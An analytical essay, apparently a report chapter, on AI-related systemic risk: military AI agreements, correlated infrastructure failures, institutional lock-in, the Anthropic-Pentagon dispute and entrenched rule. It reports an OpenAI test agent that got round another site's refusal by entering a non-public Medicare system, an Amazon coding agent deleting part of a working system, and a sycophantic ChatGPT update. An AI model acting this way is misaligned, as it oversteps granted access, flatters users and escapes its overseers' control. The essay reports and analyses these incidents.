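Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries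 should ensure AI "remains under human control".

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would have to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

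The nuclear promises cover the decision to launch, but not the software that detects an attack or drafts the options. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the phrase for different levels of automation. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

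Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. It would be much slower than the exchange's five-second halt, because officials would have to answer the phone and believe each other. It would help most with a false warning, where ten minutes might be enough for one side to explain what had happened and the other to check its radar.

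## Infrastructure that fails together

A correlated failure occurs when many systems fail at once because they share a component, model or supplier. A cyberattack on a rival's payment system or power stations also harms people who have no part in the conflict, and it can spread to organisations the attacker has never heard of if they rely on the same software.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage on the grid rose too high and some power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect. Engineers needed about 16 hours to restore the whole network. The blackout would have been a correlated failure if the plants had all stopped because they ran the same faulty control program. Engineers can limit a cascade by isolating the part that failed, but isolation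 doesn't help when every plant has the same fault, because each would fail even if it weren't connected to the others.

A correlated failure becomes a disaster in five steps:

1. Many operators of essential services adopt the same AI model or supplier, usually because it is the best or the cheapest.
2. They let go of the staff and equipment that could do the work without it.
3. The shared part stops working because of a fault, an attack or the supplier's withdrawal.
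4. The operators all stop at once, so none of them can cover for the others.
5. Repairs take longer than people's money, medicine or food will last.

### Accidents that good operators can't prevent

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that events follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone identifies it.

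His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators made decisions that made sense given what they could see. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

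Neither complexity nor tight coupling is enough alone. A university is complex, but staff usually have time to sort out a mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled, since a breach floods the valley at once, but the failure is easy to understand.

Perrow thought that the two conditions also call for opposite kinds of management. The people on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling leaves them no time for that, so they need to follow a drilled procedure exactly. He was sceptical of extra safety devices because each one adds a part that can interact with the others.

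AI agents could make both conditions worse. If one company's agent buys electricity and another's schedules repairs, engineers at both companies may not know how the two agents affect each other, and the agents may act before anyone reads their logs. But AI could also make a complex system easier to understand. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and a program that could read them all might have spotted the leak.

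Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that American aircraft carriers and air traffic control had few serious accidents even though they are complex and tightly coupled. They credited constant training, spare capacity, and rules that let junior crew halt an operation. Perrow could reply that a rare accident still happens eventually, but his theory is hard to refute because it doesn't specify when, and it is more useful for comparing systems than for predicting disasters.

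### One model in many offices

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations use the same algorithm to make similar decisions. Suppose three benefits offices each wrongly reject 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject the same person in 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of cases. If they share a model that makes the same errors at every office, this happens in 5% of cases, 400 times as often. Each office's error rate is still 5%, so an auditor who checked only one office would not detect the change.

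The offices might reasonably argue that the shared model is more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 2% of applicants, total errors would fall by 60%. But the number of people with nowhere left to apply would be 160 times as high as before, because it would include everyone in that 2%.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. Suppose ten people, one of them outstanding, apply to two firms that each hire one person in turn. Each firm's interviewers rank the outstanding applicant first 40% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A commercial program ranks her first 50% of the time and second 10% of the time, so a firm hiring alone would be more likely to get her by using the program. If both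 firms use it, they hire the top two names on the same list, and one of them gets her 60% of the time. If both rely on interviews, the chance is at least 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

Real systems rarely share all their errors. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured how many times more often every system fails the same person than if the systems' errors were independent. In the example of the three offices, that ratio is 400. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made the outcomes more uniform. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the developers adapted it.

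Buying AI models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys three leading models as a safeguard may therefore get less protection than it expects.

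The same arithmetic applies to a power grid. Suppose ten regions forecast their electricity demand, each with a typical error of 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the whole grid is 100 × √10, or about 316 megawatts. If all ten regions use one model that underestimates demand by 100 megawatts in every region, the total error is 1,000 megawatts. A grid operator who kept enough spare power stations ready for only the smaller error would run short.

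### CrowdStrike and Amazon

The best evidence about the scale of correlated failures comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update made CrowdStrike's program, which expected 20 pieces of data, look for a 21st. The program tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

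CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to start them one at a time in a repair mode and delete a file. About 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days while its rivals recovered sooner, so each company's preparations still mattered.

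The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in a group of data centres in Virginia. Two copies of a program were maintaining a list of internet addresses. The slower copy put an old list into use, and the faster one deleted it because it was old. Other computers could then no longer find one of Amazon's main databases. Engineers restored the missing entry by hand in under three hours. But by then many servers had lost contact with the database, and when they all tried to reconnect, they overwhelmed the system that manages them. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

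For Amazon's customers, this was a correlated failure. Lloyds Bank, the messaging service Signal and HMRC's website, otherwise unrelated, all had trouble because they shared a supplier. Within Amazon, it was a cascade and a good example of Perrow's two conditions. Each copy of the program followed a sensible rule, but the timing of the copies' actions caused the harm.

Language models have already had a milder failure of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company reversed the change within days. The fault reached users everywhere at about the same time. Sending an update to a few customers first reduces this risk, and CrowdStrike adopted that practice after its outage. Organisations that use a model on a supplier's servers can often stay on an older version, but only until the supplier retires it.

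Customers can also lose a supplier for political reasons. When the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, every agency that relied on it had to find a replacement at the same time, though nothing was wrong with the software.

### AI in grids, factories and banks

American utilities widely use or test AI, but much of this work is forecasting and advice rather than control of the power supply. Britain's electricity system operator, for example, has used machine-learning solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, to help decide how much spare generation to hold. A bad forecast costs money and reduces the margin for error, but engineers can see within hours that solar output is lower than predicted.

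In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several allied countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems, such as those that open valves and run pumps. They advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions and to make sure people can take over. The guidance isn't binding on most operators, but it reflects the profession's caution.

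AI agents have reportedly caused at least one outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon coding agent had deleted and rebuilt part of a working system in December, causing a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their spending. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI. The outage was tiny compared with the one in October, but an agent with the same permissions in a more important system could have done far more damage.

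Regulators know more about shared suppliers in finance than in other sectors. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms used AI. Three companies supplied 44% of the models that firms bought from outside, and three supplied 73% of the cloud services. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that banks relying on similar models could all misjudge the same risk, or buy and sell the same assets at the same time. In the flash crash, automated selling quickly triggered more selling.

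In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, warned about dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this dependence. In November 2025 European supervisors designated 19 technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business, as critical to finance, which lets the supervisors inspect them directly. Britain has a similar power, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet used it.

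Attackers can exploit shared suppliers too. British meat suppliers reported that their fridges warmed up overnight because of hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that criminals or states would probably use AI-powered malware against the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

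### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the evening of 26 November 2026, DWP noticed suspicious activity on its systems and took its online services down as a precaution. Two days later, it said that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access.

Northern Ireland runs its benefits on DWP's systems, so the shutdown also cut off online access to Universal Credit and child maintenance there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain's Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026). In Scotland, the Highland Council suspended its access to several DWP systems, although it had no evidence of an attack on its network.

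Ministers attributed the attack to AI with varying confidence. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, but later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" this. Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested AI, and the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, said his department believed AI had been used. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government had named neither a suspect nor the agency that made the assessment.

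Speed is weak evidence by itself, because hackers have used fast automated scanning tools for decades. Burnham also didn't explain whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack on its own. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out that the government's assessment isn't a completed forensic finding. The assessment is plausible, though, because the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before. If this attack also exploited familiar weaknesses, better maintenance of DWP's computers might have stopped it, whether people or AI carried it out.

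DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. It said regular payments continued throughout, and McFadden explained that the department clears payments several days in advance. Some people reported missing money, but DWP said it had seen no sign of a link to the attack.

Staff handled urgent cases by telephone and in jobcentres. DWP brought in 600 extra people to answer phones, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, or 1,400 according to Volný, a Czech news site. DWP promised to backdate delayed claims and not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the outage. Volný notes that the extra telephone staff had left other work undone, so delays could continue after the computers recovered. The civil servants' union PCS wanted jobcentres to close because staff without access to some systems couldn't do the necessary safety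 checks.

Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people receive, was back online on 2 December, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person (LBC, *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and*). The online services for state pensions and child maintenance returned about a week after the attack. DWP said it had found no evidence of data loss, but the investigation was continuing. By 3 December, DWP had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

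Burnham credited a "well-rehearsed plan", and the department did protect its most important service. Parliament may not get a full account of why that service needed protecting, because McFadden declined to promise that the government would publish all the findings. Technical details could help other hackers, which is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but a committee could read them in private. HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie* reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wants one minister to be responsible for defending government systems against AI-assisted attacks. Parliament could then at least question that minister.

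### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI was testing an AI agent in June 2026 by having it research public spending on medicine. After another site refused it data, the agent got into the system behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It opened files that weren't public, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. No service stopped working, and nobody seems to have planned an attack. The portal held no individual medical records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*.

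OpenAI recorded the incident in August, during a retrospective review of its agents' behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to checking the facts. It emailed a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, and staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law.

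The incident is relevant to correlated failure because copies of a model tend to behave alike. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and if one tries to get around a refusal, others given similar tasks may do the same. OpenAI said its review had found activity involving several Australian government websites and services, though the effects on three other public bodies were unconfirmed. The long delay also matters, because if organisations affected by a fault in a widely used agent don't learn of it for almost three months, they can't protect themselves in the meantime.

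### Why outages have not become collapse

Correlated failures have repeatedly affected millions of people, and more will follow. There is much less evidence that such a failure could leave a country without essential services for months. Amazon recovered in 15 hours, CrowdStrike's customers mostly within ten days, and DWP's main online services in about a week.

Variety among computers limited the damage in July 2024. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, and computers running other operating systems had no problem. Engineers also tend to keep the systems that shut down a dangerous process separate from the ones that run it, so a fault in a plant's software is more likely to stop production than to cause an explosion.

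Manual work can replace a good deal of automation, at least for a while. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, even though the control software was still down.

One large supplier can be safer than many small ones. A large cloud company can afford security experts that a town council can't. If 50 councils each ran their own neglected server, they might suffer more outages in total, though rarely on the same day. Monoculture can reduce ordinary failures while making the rare bad one much larger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the services can work without the shared part for a few days.

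A manual alternative may be too slow to replace a failed computer system. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for several London hospitals. Staff could no longer match patients' blood types at the usual speed, so hospitals gave more people type O blood, which is safe for most patients. The health service then had to appeal for donors, and hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments.

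DWP's telephone staff could not have replaced its payment software either. If each payment took five minutes by hand, one day's 2.5 million payments would need about 30,000 people working seven hours each, more than 20 times the highest figure for the extra staff. Staff who have not done the job by hand for years would take longer. Payments continued because DWP had cleared them in advance, which protects people only if the software is working again before those payments run out.

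A backup may also depend on whatever has failed. Suppose two suppliers are each out of service one day in 1,000. If their outages are independent, they are down together one day in a million. But if both rent servers from the same cloud company, and it has an outage one day in 10,000, they are down together about 100 times as often. The contracts may not show this shared dependence, because they often don't name a supplier's own suppliers.

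Even a separate backup can run out when everyone needs it at once. Every hospital in a city may have a contract for an emergency generator with the same hire company. Each hospital can pass its own inspection even though the company owns only enough generators for two. A regulator can find such a shortage by making all the hospitals rehearse a power cut on the same day.

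## Systems that institutions cannot remove

An agency that has let its trained staff go will struggle during an outage, and it will have the same trouble if it decides to get rid of the software for good. Institutional lock-in is lock-in inside one organisation, which can't afford to drop a system that most of the people involved want gone. The usual route is undramatic:

1. An agency buys a system that seems to work.
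2. It cuts the staff who used to do the job and connects other systems to the new one.
3. Serious harm comes to light.
4. Managers find that going back would cost more than their budget allows, or that nobody remembers how to do the work.
5. They keep the system, and leaving gets harder each year.

### Why a system stays

Some products become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur modelled the effect in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of a country's agencies prefer system A by 10 points and half prefer system B by 10 points. Each agency that adopts a system makes that system worth one point more to the others, because more people know how to use it and the supplier fixes more of its faults. The agencies choose one at a time, in random order. If chance puts A more than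 10 adopters ahead, even an agency that prefers B will choose A, and so will every agency after it. The worse system can also win. If each adopter of B added two points to its value instead of one, B would be far better once 100 agencies used it, but an early run of choices for A could still shut it out.

Paul David's example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) was the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster, and that August Dvorak himself was involved in some of the tests. They also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch. This objection works well for typewriters but less well for government,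 because a claimant can't take her case to a competing benefits office.

The costs of switching systems, such as retraining staff, moving data and running two systems at once, can keep ordinary software in place for decades. The US tax agency's main file of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s. The agency has been trying to replace it since about 2000, and has to keep collecting taxes while it does so.

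Some groups also profit from a system and will defend it. If a system does A$40 million of harm a year to 400,000 claimants, each loses A$100 on average, and few will spend a day fighting over that. A supplier earning A$15 million a year from the contract can afford a lobbyist. Officials who staked their careers on the system may help the supplier defend it.

### A sum that favours staying

Suppose an agency replaces 500 caseworkers, who cost A$40 million a year, with a system that costs A$15 million a year. Going back to caseworkers would cost an extra A$25 million a year, plus a one-time A$30 million to rehire staff and run both during the change. A manager who considers only money over the next year would therefore go back only if the system did more than A$55 million of harm in that year.

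Before the purchase, expected harm of more than A$25 million a year would have been enough reason not to buy the system. An agency whose system does A$40 million of harm a year is therefore keeping a system it would not have bought if it had known about the harm.

The manager's one-year view makes this worse. Over five years, staying costs A$200 million in harm, while going back costs A$155 million (five times A$25 million, plus A$30 million), so the public would be A$45 million better off if the agency went back. But each January the manager compares one year's cost of staying, A$40 million, with the A$55 million cost of going back that year, and postpones going back.

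The harm also has to cost the agency money. HMRC paid a total of a few thousand pounds to parents whose benefits it had wrongly suspended. If victims recover a tenth of their losses from the agency, they must lose A$550 million before the agency loses A$55 million.

This agency is entrenched but not locked in, because a national government can find A$55 million if enough voters demand it. That reasoning no longer holds if nobody is left who can do the work.

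### Whether people forget how to do the work

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics during the three months before the clinics introduced the tools and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

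The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, counting those with AI. Even with AI help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate. A loss of unaided skill wouldn't obviously explain that, but hurry or a different mix of patients might. Three months is also too short to show whether such a loss lasts.

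Research on pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose mental skills more than manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the plane well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A caseworker's job consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

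*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes the closest match to a benefits office, an accounting firm that had used software for years to handle clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered how much of the task they no longer understood. This is only one firm, but it actually removed its system, which is the step that matters here.

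An agency that has lost its skilled staff needs time as well as money to replace them. Suppose that each year a fifth of the 500 former caseworkers still available retire, forget the work or find better jobs. About 164 could return after five years and 54 after ten. If each experienced caseworker can train two others a year, the agency could rebuild its staff in about one year if it started after five years, and in about two if it started after ten. A larger budget wouldn't speed this up much, and claimants would need decisions in the meantime.

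### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, other things depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this and advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly.

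In the example, the agency could keep 50 caseworkers and have them decide a random tenth of the cases by hand. That costs A$4 million a year, or 16% of the saving. Comparing their decisions with the software's would reveal errors early, and the 50 could train others if the agency had to return to manual decisions. An agency under pressure to save money will be strongly tempted to cut these posts, particularly after a few years without major problems.

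Officials sometimes know about the harm early, so the dilemma doesn't excuse every late correction. Robodebt's pilot had indicated that most of its debts would be inaccurate, but the government didn't drop the method until 2019.

### Systems that agencies did remove

Agencies do get rid of automated systems, which is the main evidence against institutional lock-in. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 occasions on which public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused such systems, according to Carnegie UK (2022). The systems studied included ones meant to detect crime, spot fraud or decide whether child protection services should act. According to a summary reproduced by the lawyers Whittaker and Taylor, agencies cancelled systems because they didn't achieve their goals, did serious harm, or met strong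 opposition from communities, journalists or litigants.

Institutions can have practical reasons to drop a system, which is encouraging because those reasons don't depend on a scandal. In 2017 Illinois dropped a program that predicted which children were in danger. According to the Chicago Tribune, the program had estimated that more than 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but it had missed some who then died. Caseworkers can't act on 4,100 emergencies at once.

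Nari Johnson and colleagues studied how opposition works in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). They analysed 40 cases in which an organisation, public or private, abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. Campaigns went through six phases, sometimes more than once:

- discovery, when someone notices the harm
- diagnosis, when people work out its cause
- dissemination, when they publicise it
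- dialogue with the organisation
- decision, when the organisation chooses what to do
- death, when the algorithm goes out of use

Secrecy can block the first two phases, and an organisation that doesn't need to answer its critics can refuse the fourth.

How long it takes to remove a system varies widely. From 2015 until August 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. It dropped the tool shortly before a court was due to hear a challenge. In the recent wave of Flock cancellations, some towns needed only a council vote.

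Neither study measures how often agencies remove bad systems, because both collected only removals. The 61 cancellations would be 61% of 100 systems but only 1% of 6,100, and nobody has a full list of the systems that agencies in those countries have run. The samples probably also lean towards systems that were easy to drop, such as pilots in offices that still employed the staff who had done the work before. The studies are good evidence that removal is possible, but weak evidence about a system that has been in place for 15 years.

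### SyRI and what came after it

A court can remove a system while the practice behind it continues. Under legislation from 2014, Dutch authorities used SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighbourhoods to combine data from many public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the system worked. The government didn't appeal.

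SyRI's removal looks clean, but the system was also easy to give up. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had uncovered no new fraud. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected to the lack of safeguards in this law.

Critics say that similar tools soon returned. In *The Algorithm Addiction* (2022), the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the authorities kept using a slightly altered version of SyRI after the ruling. Parliament later passed an act that lets named partnerships of public and private bodies share and analyse data to fight organised crime and fraud. Privacy groups call it "Super SyRI", while its supporters point to its safeguards. If the critics are right, the tools returned because of steady political demand for catching fraudsters. The four sources of lock-in aren't needed to explain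 this, and a government could have stopped using the tools by deciding to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder case, because it involves a supplier trying to limit a system as well as a government trying to drop one. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the main account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

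On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

Civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Agencies that can do this are not locked in, and replacing a language model may generally be easier than replacing a payments database.

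The armed forces gave themselves six months to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying them during that time, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude reportedly still in use inside Maven. A six-month delay is well short of lock-in, but it is a long time during a war. Anthropic could not simply withdraw either, since Hegseth had threatened three days before the ban to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

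#### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
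| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that § 3252 concerns covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence of bad faith, because removing software during an operation could be more dangerous than leaving it in temporarily.

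The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and that ordinary procurement rules already allowed it to remove Anthropic's products.

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the exclusion was lawful. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports his reasoning that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. He reasoned that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.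 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts considered partly different things. Lin stressed that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter a model once it was installed. The appeals majority was more concerned with training. The record before it describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Unlike a contract clause, a trained refusal can stop a model in the middle of an operation. But the majority's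 reading is too broad, since other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

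### Who should set the limits

The case for the state starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier able to withhold important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. One piece of evidence for this worry is a Pentagon official's statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want a mission to depend on that call. A company with worse motives could also refuse in order to get a higher price or favour a foreign customer.

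One argument for letting a supplier refuse is that its developers are well placed to judge what their system can do reliably. Anthropic said its tests showed that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control. It accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. If so, "all lawful uses" is a weak limit, because it permits whatever legislators failed to foresee. A supplier's refusal is also one of the few checks that can be applied before harm is done.

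Both sides have a point, but a supplier's refusal constrains the government less than either side suggests. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break. A refusal stops the government only if the government can't easily replace the product, so a supplier's power to impose limits, wise or unwise, grows with the government's dependence on it. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's two limits should be uneasy about relying on that power, because the next company to hold it may want something else.

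Congress could limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. The limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and a later Congress could change them.

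## Rulers who can no longer be removed

Voters can change a bad law on military AI only while they can still replace the people who made it. Entrenched rule is a form of lock-in in which nobody inside or outside the country can remove the ruler, or his chosen successor, without suffering unbearable losses, even if most people want him gone.

An ordinary dictator also avoids fair elections, but he can still lose power. The length of his rule is a poor guide to whether he can be removed. Muammar Gaddafi had governed Libya for almost 42 years when rebels overthrew him in 2011, so he wasn't entrenched, at least by the end. Entrenched rule also differs from totalitarianism, in which the state demands complete submission from everyone. A ruler might let people read and worship as they like and still be impossible to remove.

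### How autocrats fall

Most dictators who lose power irregularly lose it to people they work with rather than to a popular uprising. The political scientist Milan Svolik found this in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), where he studied authoritarian leaders who fell by irregular means between 1946 and 2008 and could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
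|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are members of the ruler's circle, government or security forces. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers take part, as when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules, so it doesn't measure how often succession changes a dictatorship. It also counts rulers rather than regimes, and a regime can survive the loss of its leader, as the Soviet state did for 27 years after Khrushchev's removal.

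Popular uprisings may also depend on what insiders do. In December 1989 a rally in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest.

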